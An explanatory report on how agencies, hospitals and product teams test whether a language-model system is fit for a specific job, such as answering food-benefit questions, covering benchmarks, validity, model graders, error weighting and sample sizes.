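# How organizations judge whether a language model is fit for a specific job before deploying it

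## What does it mean for a language model to be fit for a job?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict what text comes next. After further training it also follows instructions, so people can give it any task they can describe in words. One model can draft a letter to a landlord, summarize a medical visit and explain a pension rule. Its maker tested some of what it can do, but could not have tested most of the jobs that customers later give it. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* makes this point about US food benefits (Propel builds software for people who receive them). Developers have strong reasons to write tests of programming and mathematics, but few to write tests about a single welfare program.

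The organization that wants to use the model therefore has to judge whether it is fit for the job, meaning whether it will meet the requirements of one stated piece of work, in the place where that work happens and with the people involved. Agencies, hospitals, banks and employers use some mix of tests, questionnaires, purchasing competitions, trial runs and human review, any of which can miss something the job requires.

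### The model and the system around it

The public rarely uses a language model on its own. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, runs on a Claude model from the US company Anthropic, and Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the components built around it. One component sorts incoming messages into greetings, requests for advice and questions that official guidance can answer. A filter blocks inappropriate questions. A search component finds relevant GOV.UK pages, favouring current, authoritative ones, and the model has written instructions to answer only from those pages and cite them. Another filter checks the draft answer. The system consists of the model, these components and instructions, the screen, the permissions and the staff procedures.

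A change to any part of the system can change the answers. For *Public Benefits Bench*, first published in June 2026 and since revised, the model-evaluation company Vals AI worked with policy experts on questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps). It ran each model four ways: alone, with web search, with the chance to ask the claimant follow-up questions, and with both. Claude Opus 4.8 met 36.6% of the experts' criteria alone and 68.1% with both. The additions also changed how models ranked against each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat MiniMax-M3 by 34.7% to 26.9% when each ran alone, but lost by 53.8% to 64.1% when each had both additions. An agency that chose between those two by testing them alone would have picked Gemini, the weaker of the two once both additions were in place.

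Researchers who study evaluation also distinguish between a model and the product built on it. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 19 people who build such products, separates model-level from product-level evaluation. Model-level evaluation relies mainly on benchmarks (fixed public sets of questions for comparing models in general), while product-level evaluation covers the interface, the workflow and the context of use. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), a study of hiring, treats readiness as a property of the configured system. The models it tested generally registered differences in applicants' qualifications better when asked for a numerical score than when asked for a pass or fail.

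### What a model can do and what a job needs

A system is fit for a job if it reliably meets the job's requirements where it will be used and for the people who will use it. Fitness requires more than capability, which means only that the model can produce a right answer. For example, Propel likes to ask new models about the asset limit for SNAP. In September 2025, a model that answered $3,000, or $4,500 for a household with an elderly or disabled member, had the federal rule right. But if someone who has just lost a job asks whether $10,000 in the bank rules them out, the federal figure suggests that it does, even though most states have dropped the limit for most applicants.

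Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* reports how 44 models answered the $10,000 question in August and September 2025. Older models, such as GPT-3.5, tended to suggest that the person was probably ineligible, which would have misled most applicants in 37 states and Washington, DC. The best newer models named the 13 states that still applied a limit and told everyone else that savings would probably not matter. Better models have therefore largely stopped making this error, but a model could have answered an exam question about the federal limit correctly and still told eligible people that they probably didn't qualify.

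### An assistant for benefit claimants

Suppose a US state agency wants an assistant to answer questions from people who claim benefits or are considering it. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that some states are already rolling out chatbots for eligibility questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The job requires knowing the current local rules, tailoring answers to each claimant's circumstances, handing off hard cases, treating similar cases alike, and not promising anything that only the agency can decide. A model could do very well on a general exam and still fail at all of these tasks.

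The experts who worked with Vals AI found that models struggled when the answer depended on the practice of a state, county or office, on recent changes in the law, or on several rules at once. One sample conversation is about how long unspent benefits stay on a payment card in Missouri after eligibility ends. Federal rules let states choose between a 274-day clock that restarts with every purchase and one that runs from each deposit regardless of purchases. Missouri uses the second. The model explained both methods but could not find out which one Missouri had chosen, because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password, so it advised the claimant to plan for the stricter one. That is about as good an answer as public sources allow, but a Missouri caseworker could give a fuller one in a sentence. The model would need access to the memos to match that, and greater capability alone would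 not be enough.

The right answer to a question can depend on the claimant's circumstances. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, wrote 770 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. In one, a client wants to deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, which a senior on Social Security may do but a younger adult with no legal disability may not. Exam questions supply such facts, but claimants often leave them out because they don't know which ones matter, so the assistant has to ask. In the Vals AI study, letting models ask follow-up questions raised the average score from 28.2% to 52.7%, while web search alone raised it only to 32.7%. Some of that gain comes from the test's design, which withheld part of the context unless the model asked, though real claimants probably withhold context unintentionally too.

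A model should stop when it can't answer and refer the user to the right person, but ordinary exams can discourage this. If a blank scores the same as a wrong answer, guessing cannot lower the score. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, put more than 22,000 prompts about public services to a range of models, several of them small, and found that they rarely responded that they didn't know, as Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reported. One model wrongly restricted Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people who bring up a child whose parents have died, to guardians of a child who has died. GOV.UK Chat's designers chose to have it give a partial answer, or none, where the guidance runs out. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that it answers 88% of in-scope questions. However,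 it could not yet hand a user over to a member of staff, so it met only half of the referral requirement, and the claimant still had to find the right person.

A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether it gives people in the same situation the same answer. If an assistant answers some type of question correctly 90% of the time and its errors are random, about 18% of pairs of neighbours in identical situations will get one right answer and one wrong one. Errors may also depend on how the user writes. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports this effect in a study that included questions on eligibility for 50 US government benefits.

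The limit on promises differs because it concerns authority rather than knowledge. Roy and colleagues make this distinction for recruiters, who can use their judgment to recognize that an applicant's experience satisfies a requirement but may not have the power to waive it. Similarly, the assistant may explain that savings do not count in this state, but it may not assure a claimant that the claim will succeed or that the office will overlook a late form. General exams have no questions about this limit because someone taking an exam has no employer and no assigned powers to exceed.

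### Four decisions in any evaluation

Once an agency has its list of requirements, it must turn them into a test. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that people often fail to separate four choices: what quality matters (the construct), how to observe it (the measurement), how to turn the observation into a number (the metric), and what number is good enough (the criterion, or acceptance threshold). A team that calls its evaluation useless may have made a mistake in any of these choices, and fixing one will not fix another.

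Two published results show why the choices need separating. GOV.UK Chat's latest accuracy score is 90%. On October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score of 50 models on Public Benefits Bench, at 76.93%. The scores come from different metrics, though both could be read as the share of answers that were right. Government Digital Service assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, so an answer that deals with part of the question usually counts as a failure. On Public Benefits Bench, Vals AI scores each criterion separately, with about seven to a question, so an answer that meets six of them earns most of the credit. Claude Opus 5's score would almost certainly be lower under the Government Digital Service's rule.

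Measurements of a model's performance can also be wrong. Vals AI uses one AI model to play the claimant and another to grade the conversation. When it compared the grader with SNAP experts on 124 criteria, the two agreed 80.6% of the time. The grader failed 15 criteria that the experts had passed and passed 7 that the experts had failed, so the published scores are probably a little low. Differences of a point or two between models mean little.

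Organizations' values influence the thresholds they set. When Vals AI first published its study in June 2026, the best model scored 71.7%, and the company judged all the models too weak to trust with benefits guidance. Whether such a score is poor depends partly on the baseline, which is how well people do the job now. Gosciak and colleagues found that experienced nonprofit caseworkers, without a chatbot, averaged 49% on a test where random guessing would score 20 to 25%. A chatbot that the company Nava had built for such caseworkers scored 85% on the study's questions. The comparison favors the chatbot because the researchers chose difficult questions and told the caseworkers not to look anything up. Still, an agency that required 90% would have rejected a tool that scored 36 points higher than the unaided caseworkers.

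A single threshold also gives all errors the same weight. Telling an eligible person that they are ineligible does more harm than getting an office's opening hours wrong, so an agency may reasonably want a separate, much stricter limit for the first kind of mistake. The agency can calculate how many test cases it needs to distinguish 90% accuracy from 85%, and the number is larger than most people expect.

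### Two kinds of evidence from staff selection

Employers faced a version of this problem long before language models, when they had to justify the tests they gave job applicants. Under the US hiring guidelines of 1978, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a test has content validity if data show its content to be "representative of important aspects of performance on the job". A test has criterion validity if its scores track some outside measure, above all how well people later perform. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies both ideas to AI. Content validity then depends on whether an evaluation covers everything it is meant to measure or only the part that is easy to measure, and criterion validity depends on whether its scores predict performance in deployment.

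For the claimant assistant, content validity requires test questions about lost cards, missed interviews and misreported income, in roughly the mixture and wording that the agency receives. Existing tests fall short of this. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) starts from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, so it can't cover the unpublished practice of a local office. Gosciak and colleagues took their topics from federal records of SNAP errors, and their caseworkers thought that only about half of the questions resembled day-to-day situations. Choosing topics this way helps to find costly mistakes but gives a poor estimate of everyday accuracy. An average across topics may also misrepresent accuracy on any one of them. LITRG, a British group that advises people on low incomes about tax, tried GOV.UK Chat on tax questions alone and found accuracy below the official 90%, though in a much smaller sample.

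Criterion validity is harder to establish, mostly because of timing. An employer can test a hundred recruits and compare their scores with their work a year later. The agency has only one or two candidate systems and, before release, no record of wrong claims, appeals or repeat calls to compare with their scores. So it will usually decide based on content evidence.

The use also affects what the evidence supports. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains, validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, and a case for it requires a chain of inferences: from performance to a score, from the score to similar tasks, from those tasks to the real setting, and from there to a decision. To justify using an assistant that gets 90% on 300 test questions, the agency must believe that the grading was right, that the assistant would do as well on similar questions,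 that the result will hold for claimants who type on a phone and leave out half the facts, and that 90% is enough given the harm its errors could do. A general exam can be sound on the first two points and give no support for the third. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) takes a similar view of hiring software, where validation has to connect the job, the measures and the personnel decision. A test that justifies an assistant for trained caseworkers may therefore not justify the same assistant for the public.

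### The usual order of checks

Practice varies, but most organizations begin by classifying risk, which means judging who could be harmed if the system is wrong and how badly. Governments may do this with an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured questionnaire about a planned system's purpose, effects and safeguards. The answers often determine which requirements apply to the system. Organizations then write down what they need and compare products before buying one. They test the system on cases from the job, run a pilot with a limited number of real users, and seek formal approval from someone who has the power to refuse it. They continue to monitor the system for as long as it runs.

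GOV.UK Chat went through the later stages slowly. The team had a prototype in July 2023. In one public pilot, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions, and in a later one, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. On March 26, 2026, the team released it to all users of the app without publicity. At the public launch in May, Government Digital Service (2026) reported that more than 7,800 people had used it in the weeks after that release and that its performance had matched that of the recent pilot. Amanda Renteria, who heads the nonprofit Code for America, similarly advised in Axios that US benefit programs try a system in small counties before the whole state and watch for sharp drops in the number of people found eligible.

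Organizations may need to judge fitness again after deployment, because changing the model produces a different system from the one they tested. GOV.UK Chat's builders designed it so that they can replace its model when new ones are released, and any agency that buys a model from a supplier will have to decide every few months whether to switch.

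## What do organizations test before release?

Few organizations publish their scores and describe their pilots, as GOV.UK Chat's builders did, so most of the evidence about testing before release comes from interviews and surveys in which people describe their own work. The most common check is a person reading outputs and deciding whether they look right. Fixed test sets are less common, and much of the checking happens after real users have started using the system.

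### What product teams do

The fullest account comes from van der Maden and colleagues, who interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Their products included a tool for analyzing legal documents, a voice interface for cars and an assistant for municipal services. The interviewees worked in firms ranging from fewer than five people to very large companies, and they mostly built on models that another company had trained. The researchers sorted what they heard into ten practices.

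| Practice | Interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 | Trying to make an early version fail |
| User feedback | 17 | Thumbs up or down; watching people think aloud |
| Expert review | 15 | Lawyers checking legal accuracy |
| Automated tests | 13 | Public leaderboards; a second model as grader |
| Working out what to measure | 14 | Turning "useful" into "saves money or improves quality" |
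| Choosing metrics | 14 | Picking one number that managers can follow |
| Turning one-off checks into reusable tools | 11 | An in-house test platform |
| Getting colleagues to agree on aims | 13 | A workshop on what each team means by quality |
| Recording methods | 6 | Cards that define each metric |
| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 | Asking to join a project at the design stage |

In a vibe check, someone types in prompts and judges the replies by feel. The process can be systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same prompt for several fictional characters, read the lines aloud and recorded scores in a large spreadsheet. A data scientist working on law-enforcement software used first impressions to decide what to look for, then generated many more responses with different models and settings for users to rate. Public benchmarks played a small part. Several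 interviewees used leaderboards to narrow their list of models, but none ran a full standard benchmark on the finished product, and one called such tests "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, closely studied 20 teams that build agents, systems in which a language model carries out several steps of a task and uses other software. Fifteen of the teams had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. All three methods require people to be using the system already. The other five teams built their own test sets, and four of those teams used material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. In regulated fields, where public data are scarce, collecting and labeling test cases could take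 months.

The same researchers also ran a survey. They advertised it at a conference and a meetup, in an online course and on social media, so it has no meaningful response rate. It drew 306 responses, 86 of them about systems in use or in pilot, but only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods, which allowed more than one choice. About 23 of the 31 used human checking, 16 used a second model and 13 used fixed rules. Pan and colleagues conclude that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but that figure is the share who used human checking at all, not a measure of how much they relied on it. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error with 31 answers would be roughly 15 percentage points either way.

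Only 39% of the teams with deployed agents compared them with a baseline such as existing software or staff, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. Many teams relied on limiting what the agent could do. Some agents could only write a report for an engineer, and others needed an expert's approval before acting. These limits make errors the team didn't test for less harmful, provided the reviewer catches them.

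In an earlier study, *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and emailed a survey to 12,878 more. They surveyed so many because they could not tell exactly who worked on language-model features. They received 332 replies, a response rate under 3%, and only 182 of those were for the part about language models. In that part, 76.6% reported the burden of manual effort, 46.5% said the choice of metrics tended to be ad hoc, and 36.3% said proper evaluation was missing or inconsistent.

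These figures are shares of people who reported a problem. Van der Maden and colleagues instead cite them as 76.6% of effort going into manual testing and only 36.3% of teams having proper evaluation, which reverses the meaning of the second figure. Because so few people replied, the survey is better evidence that these problems were familiar at Microsoft in 2024 than of how common they were.

At Microsoft, a Deployment Safety Board had to approve every feature built on a language model, and approve it again after a significant change such as a new model. The board confirmed that the team had carried out the company's standard checks for responsible AI, including those for harmful content, privacy and security. Each team largely had to work out for itself whether its feature did its job well, often with metrics it had to invent. All the interviewed teams also released in stages, starting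 inside the company, and one engineer recalled learning from the first stage that the feature "was not good".

### Results that teams cannot act on

A failed test of a language-model product often doesn't show which part caused the failure, whereas in ordinary software it usually points to a piece of code. Suppose the claimant assistant gives the wrong deadline for an appeal. The search component may have found an old page, an instruction in the prompt to keep answers short may have led the model to omit an exception, or the model may have misread the right page. Each of these problems needs a different fix, but the score is the same for all three.

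Of the 19 people Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 described a "results-actionability gap", in which an evaluation reveals a problem but not what to change. One said the fault might lie in a combination of six parts, so the team needed a separate set of tests to find it. Even with only two settings for each part, there would be 64 combinations to try. User feedback can be just as hard to act on. A young Black woman found one team's chatbot patronizing, which its developers had not noticed. They accepted the complaint but could not tell whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

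The other four challenges come earlier in the process, and previous studies had already described them. Ten interviewees said colleagues could not agree on what the evaluation was for. Thirteen struggled to define a good result, thirteen struggled to choose a method, and ten lacked the equipment, stable software or expert time to test properly.

A researcher at a company that makes case-management software called a meeting about quality and discovered that the designers, product managers and engineers meant different things by the word. They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether an answer is supported by the customer's documents, partly because it was the idea people rejected least. A grounded answer can still fail the user, for example if an assistant quotes the federal asset limit for food benefits in a state that has dropped the limit.

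The researcher then asked what the company would do if the groundedness score was 0.5. The engineers said they would watch for trends, but nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score.

Some teams had found ways to narrow the gap. They changed one thing at a time and recorded the effect, or used a shared log to turn impressions into testable claims. One data scientist listed outcomes to avoid, derived requirements from the list and tied every test to a requirement, so when a test failed, they at least knew which requirement the product had missed. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend these habits but did not compare the resulting products with other teams' products.

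### Is informal judgment good enough?

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgment is a necessary adaptation to language models, whereas earlier researchers mostly treated manual checking as a stopgap until better metrics arrived. They think researchers should help teams do it more systematically instead of trying to replace it. They give four reasons. General-purpose models have no single job, so teams learn little about a particular product from general scores. Replies vary from one run to the next, and users may reasonably disagree about which is better. Familiar metrics produce numbers but don't show teams what to do next. Finally, busy teams often think new evaluation tools aren't worth the time it takes to learn them.

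Informal checking can catch problems that developers' tests miss, but it depends heavily on who does it. None of the tests the chatbot's developers had thought to write would have checked whether it was patronizing. A user noticed that it was, after the developers had judged it acceptable.

It is also bad at estimating how often something goes wrong. If a system gives a harmful answer to one request in 50, a tester who tries 30 requests has about a 55% chance of seeing no harmful answers. That result would reassure the tester, but the system would give harmful answers on its first day in a public service with thousands of users.

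The strongest argument for an acceptance threshold is that a team can refuse to release a system without knowing why it scored badly, even though it needs to know the cause to repair it. The results-actionability gap therefore helps explain why improvement is slow, but it doesn't justify going without a threshold. One interviewee said that when a team has no threshold, the findings arrive late, everyone agrees to deal with them after launch, and the product keeps known faults that nobody will pay to fix. Van der Maden and colleagues counter that teams now renegotiate what counts as success on each project because models change so fast. That may well be true, but a team can still agree on a threshold before it sees the score.

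The argument that informal judgment is necessary also applies to some jobs more than others. There may be no correct answer about the tone of a children's story, but there usually is one about whether a state counts savings, and an agency can write it down. Interviews cannot show whether informal judgment is necessary, because people who simply lacked time or training would describe much the same habits. Several interviewees wanted something more formal than they had, and one called the team's own approach "not at all scientific".

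One health system's experience suggests that formal criteria can change which product an organization chooses. Its staff were choosing an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, and they expected a well-established supplier to suit them best. They set their criteria beforehand and tested the products in parallel. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (2026) reports that a lesser-known product did better in the clinic than a prominent competitor. This is a single case, but reputation and first impressions would probably have led the staff to choose the competitor. Organizations seem best served by using informal checks to decide what to test and thresholds to decide whether the system has passed.

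### Using a second model as the grader

Reading every answer is slow, so many teams have another language model grade some of them, which is often called LLM-as-a-judge. The team first writes a rubric, which might require an answer to state the deadline, name the right form and promise nothing about the outcome. For each test case, the software sends the grader the question, the answer and the rubric, sometimes with source documents or a reference answer. The grader returns a score, or a pass or fail, often with its reasons. The team can then repeat several hundred tests whenever it changes the prompt.

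At Microsoft, 50.6% of respondents had tried using language models as graders, and only 3.3% had found it useless. But 65.6% reported that evaluations using language models were unreliable, so they often had to repeat a test to learn whether a failure was real. Some interviewees called the graders "flaky". The problem may be less common now because models have improved greatly since 2024. Of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, three used model graders, and one had rejected them because nobody could trace how they reached a score.

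Nahar and colleagues cite research in which language models used as graders gave high marks to text they would have been likely to generate, whatever the criteria. They also found teams using graders for checks that ordinary software can do with certainty, such as whether generated code has valid syntax. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) reports that graders sometimes agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but that small changes in the graders' instructions can bias the results.

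A grader also has only the information the team gives it and what it learned in training. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes newer graders that run their own checks before reaching a verdict. These could look up a published rule that the test omits, but not an unpublished one such as Missouri's rule on unspent benefits.

For these reasons, a team has to check the grader against people. Experts grade a sample of the same answers, preferably without seeing the grader's grades, and the team compares the two sets of grades. Vals AI did this for its food-benefits test and found about 81% agreement. It also helps to know how often two experts agree with each other, since a grader is unlikely to agree with experts more often than that.

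A grader's rate of agreement with experts can mislead when most answers are right. If experts would pass 900 of 1,000 answers, a grader that passed everything would agree with them 90% of the time and catch no errors. A better grader might pass 95% of the good answers and catch 70% of the bad ones. It would agree with the experts on 925 answers and report a pass rate of 88.5%, close to the true 90%, but it would also pass 30 of the 100 bad answers. That grader would be quite good for comparing two versions of a system, but a poor choice for deciding which answers reach the public without a person reading them first.

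Every team in Pan and colleagues' case studies that used a model grader also used human review. They describe a setup in which the grader scores its confidence in each response, experts review the low-confidence ones, and the team rereads a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal errors that the grader was confident about, but a small sample reveals few. In the example above, the grader passed 885 answers, 30 of which were wrong. If the team reread a random 5% of them, or 44, it would find one or two of the errors on average, and about one time in five it would find none.

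One Microsoft team checked its grader by having the product show users the grader's rating and ask whether they agreed and what rating they would give. A gap between the two ratings suggested a problem with the prompts. This works when users can recognize a good result, such as a draft of their own email, but a claimant who asks about an unfamiliar rule generally can't judge the answer.

### What hospitals check

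Large surveys have asked US hospitals about testing AI on their own patients' data, but the testing questions cover predictive AI, which is older than language models. Predictive AI estimates the chance of an event, such as a patient's return to hospital within a month. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey that 51% of nonfederal acute care hospitals answered. Among those that used predictive AI, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy and 71% had checked all or most. For bias, the figures were 74% and 57%, and for monitoring after introduction, 79% and 58%.

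Each hospital's respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about its information technology, but 15% did not know whether their hospital had checked models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had checked them for bias. Only about 3% said their hospital had checked no models for accuracy, so the main uncertainty is about the hospitals whose respondents did not know.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analyzed the same survey with a somewhat different count of users. Among hospitals with predictive models, 46.7% had done all three kinds of check on most or all of their models, while 32.6% had done none of the three on that many. The survey also found that 31.5% of all hospitals already used language models built into patient-record systems, and another 24.7% planned to use them within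 a year.

Within those two groups, hospitals that did all three checks on their predictive models were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using language models already than hospitals that did only one. The hospitals that checked more may have been waiting for better evidence. The supplier seems to have mattered more, since hospitals that got predictive AI from the company behind their record system were 22.4 points more likely to be early users. A single survey cannot establish the cause of either difference, but the results give little sign that hospitals adopted language models because they were able to test them.

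Hospitals' use of generative AI then grew very quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, inside or outside the record system, and 73% used AI scribes. The response rate was 55%. The paper has no results on testing, so these surveys show how many hospitals test predictive AI and how many use language models, but not how many test the language models they use.

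The 82% figure for predicting readmissions should not be applied to drafting clinical notes. A hospital can check a prediction against its records, which show whether the patient came back within the month. To check a drafted note, someone has to listen to the visit again, because the hospital has no correct version to compare it with.

Accounts from individual hospitals suggest that testing of language models varies a lot. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025) describes a hospital where doctors from several specialties helped develop a tool for the record system. Before it went live, the developers demonstrated it to these doctors in a one-hour session. Doctors can spot a confusing screen or an obvious mistake in an hour, but that is far too short to estimate how often the tool is wrong.

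A medical group that introduced an AI scribe asked clinicians to audit random notes themselves. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) reports that the clinicians considered the scribe safe as long as someone reviewed every note before submission, because hallucinations (statements with no basis in the visit) and omissions occurred, though infrequently. Self-auditing is probably worst at catching omissions, since the clinician has to remember what the note lacks.

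In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026), some clinicians in hospital trials of AI scribes said they had not been able to assess the products fully before decisions were made. One recalled that the discussions had centered on price, quality, usability and compliance.

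## How can a test be built from what a job requires?

A test on enough of the job's real work can show how often a system is wrong, which an hour's demonstration cannot. Suppose again that a state agency wants an assistant for people who claim food benefits. It has to divide the job into tasks, collect cases of each, write down what a good answer contains and decide which errors would do the most harm. It also needs to know how well its own staff answer the same questions. Then it can set a threshold for passing and run the test.

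### Dividing the job into tasks

People who do a job well usually know more about what it requires than the job description records. Before writing any code, Propel therefore had an expert on food benefits ask many models many questions and take notes on the answers. The expert found that answering a policy question from federal law and a state manual is a different task from helping someone renew their benefits, where plain wording matters more. The best answer may also depend on whose interests it serves, since a state agency has to consider all its claimants, while a legal aid attorney represents one client.

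Propel eventually sorted its tests into four areas: facts about the program, recognizing what an answer depends on (such as the claimant's state), practical help with things like applications and refusals, and writing that claimants can follow. Models that did well on facts sometimes did poorly on practical help, which a test of facts alone would have missed.

The agency can also write down what a good caseworker does in each task. For example, when a claimant has missed a deadline, the caseworker finds out which one, checks the current rule, explains any right of appeal and passes the case to a colleague authorized to accept a late form. Testers can then check whether the assistant does each of these things and leaves the decision to the agency.

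### Choosing the cases

The best source of test cases is usually the agency's own record of calls and messages, with personal details removed, because invented questions tend to be too tidy. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* used a language model to write 22,066 questions and answers, and had it imitate posts from online forums to avoid this problem. But the number of questions on each topic depends on the number of gov.uk pages about it, not the number of people who ask, so an overall score doesn't estimate how often the public would get a right answer.

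A purely random sample of real questions contains few of the rare kinds. Suppose 1% of the agency's questions are about appeal deadlines. A random sample of 300 would include about three of them, too few to judge how well the model answers them. The agency can instead draw 100 questions of each kind and weight the results by how common each kind is. The figures below are invented.

| Kind of question | Share of real questions | Right answers out of 100 |
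|---|---|---|
| Lost cards, opening hours and other routine matters | 90% | 97 |
| Eligibility | 9% | 90 |
| Appeal deadlines | 1% | 70 |

The assistant got 86% of the test questions right, but its accuracy is 96% when each type of question is weighted by its share of real use. The agency would be wrong to publish 86% as the assistant's accuracy. Relying on the 96% alone would also be unwise, because if the assistant answers 10,000 questions a month, about 30 people will get a wrong answer about an appeal.

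It also helps to include pairs of cases that differ in one detail. Propel asks its question about $10,000 in savings once for a resident of Texas, where the expected answer is no, and once for a resident of California, where it is yes. A model that always answered no would get the Texas case right, so an agency could give credit only when both answers are correct.

### Writing the reference answers

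Graders use a reference answer to decide what to accept. For a simple fact, such as the maximum benefit for one person, it can be a number that software looks for. Propel has experts enter such questions and answers in a spreadsheet that a testing tool can run directly. Most claimants' questions need a short list of what the answer must include and must avoid. Each list should give the source of the rule and the date when someone last checked it, because a rule change can make a right answer wrong.

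Sometimes the best answer is a question or a referral. Propel asks when someone who has just been hired must report the new income, and the expected answer is that it depends. In another version, the person lives in California and has an income reporting threshold of "N/A", so the expected answer is that they can wait until their next report or renewal. A test with only the second version would not show whether the assistant knows what to ask. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* adjusted its process so that reference answers would not refer people elsewhere unnecessarily. This makes sense for a test of facts, but the agency would have to add cases in which a referral is the right answer.

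Two experts should write answers to the hardest cases separately, because their disagreements are informative. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads invoices and bank statements, gives four reasons two people may disagree: one may have made a mistake, the evidence may be ambiguous, the instructions may be unclear, or the source may contradict itself. If the evidence is ambiguous, Lonkar recommends recording the ambiguity instead of inventing a single right answer.

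Propel's *Beyond Average* describes an invented case in which Maria shares an apartment with an ex-partner, Jordan, and qualifies for food benefits only if Jordan is not part of her household. They say they buy and cook food separately, but Jordan has sometimes paid part of her rent. Propel had a model read the file in three roles. As a legal aid attorney, it put 80% on Jordan being outside the household. It put 50% on checking further as an eligibility worker and 46% as a program director. Because all three readings came from one model, they are weak evidence of how real professionals would differ. They are still an easy way to find cases worth showing to real professionals, and if those people also disagree, the reference answer should probably be a referral.

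### Weighing errors by the harm they do

The agency next decides how bad each kind of error would be. Lonkar suggests five classes, from cosmetic errors to those critical for safety or the law, and assigns them according to how people will use the output. A wrong date may matter little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. For the claimant assistant, telling an eligible person that they don't qualify would belong in one of the worst classes, since they may never find out that the answer was wrong.

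Suppose the agency tests two systems on 1,000 questions and counts a severe error as 100 times as bad as a minor one.

| | Minor errors | Severe errors | Accuracy | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50 | 10 | 94% | 1,050 |
| System B | 99 | 1 | 90% | 199 |

System A is more accurate but does about five times as much harm. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, but the choice between these systems hardly depends on it, because System B does less harm as long as a severe error is more than about 5.4 times as bad as a minor one.

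Weighting doesn't fully solve the problem, because good results on easy questions can still make up for bad results on critical ones. Lonkar proves that under any weighted average, one system can outscore another while doing worse on the critical part. For example, if critical questions carry 20% of the marks, a system that fails all of them and gets everything else right scores 80%, which beats a system that scores 75% on every part. Lonkar proposes a separate limit for each kind of critical error, which the system must meet whatever its average. The organization sets these limits before it sees the results and does not relax them afterwards.

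### Measuring how well people do the job now

Some managers have never checked how often their staff are right, and may assume that they nearly always are. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) shows how an organization could check. Between February and May 2025, auditors called the tax agency's staff 167 times with general questions. Answers about benefits were accurate 56% of the time and complete 33% of the time. Answers about individual taxes were accurate 17% of the time.

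The claimant agency should give its staff and the assistant the same cases, let the staff use their normal reference materials, and grade both by the same rules. It should also count people who never get an answer. Canada's tax agency received more than 32 million calls in its 2024–25 fiscal year, and just over 10 million reached a member of staff, although automated services may have helped some of the other callers.

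Beating a baseline of 17% doesn't justify accepting a system, since almost anything would beat it. But the baseline affects when the assistant should refer a case to staff. Lonkar shows that a referral lowers the expected cost when the chance that the system is right is below 1 − r − c/L. Here r is the chance that the answer is still wrong after a person reviews it, c is the cost of the review, and L is the loss from a wrong answer.

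If a review costs $10, an error costs $500 and reviewers leave 5% of answers wrong, the assistant should refer any case it has less than a 93% chance of getting right. If reviewers left 44% wrong, the error rate on the Canadian benefits calls, the threshold would fall to 54%, because referring doubtful cases to badly informed staff does little for claimants.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the assistant passes every case. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it would pass n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%. With any higher rate, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

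p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version of this result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Cases tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
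| 2,995 | 0.1% |

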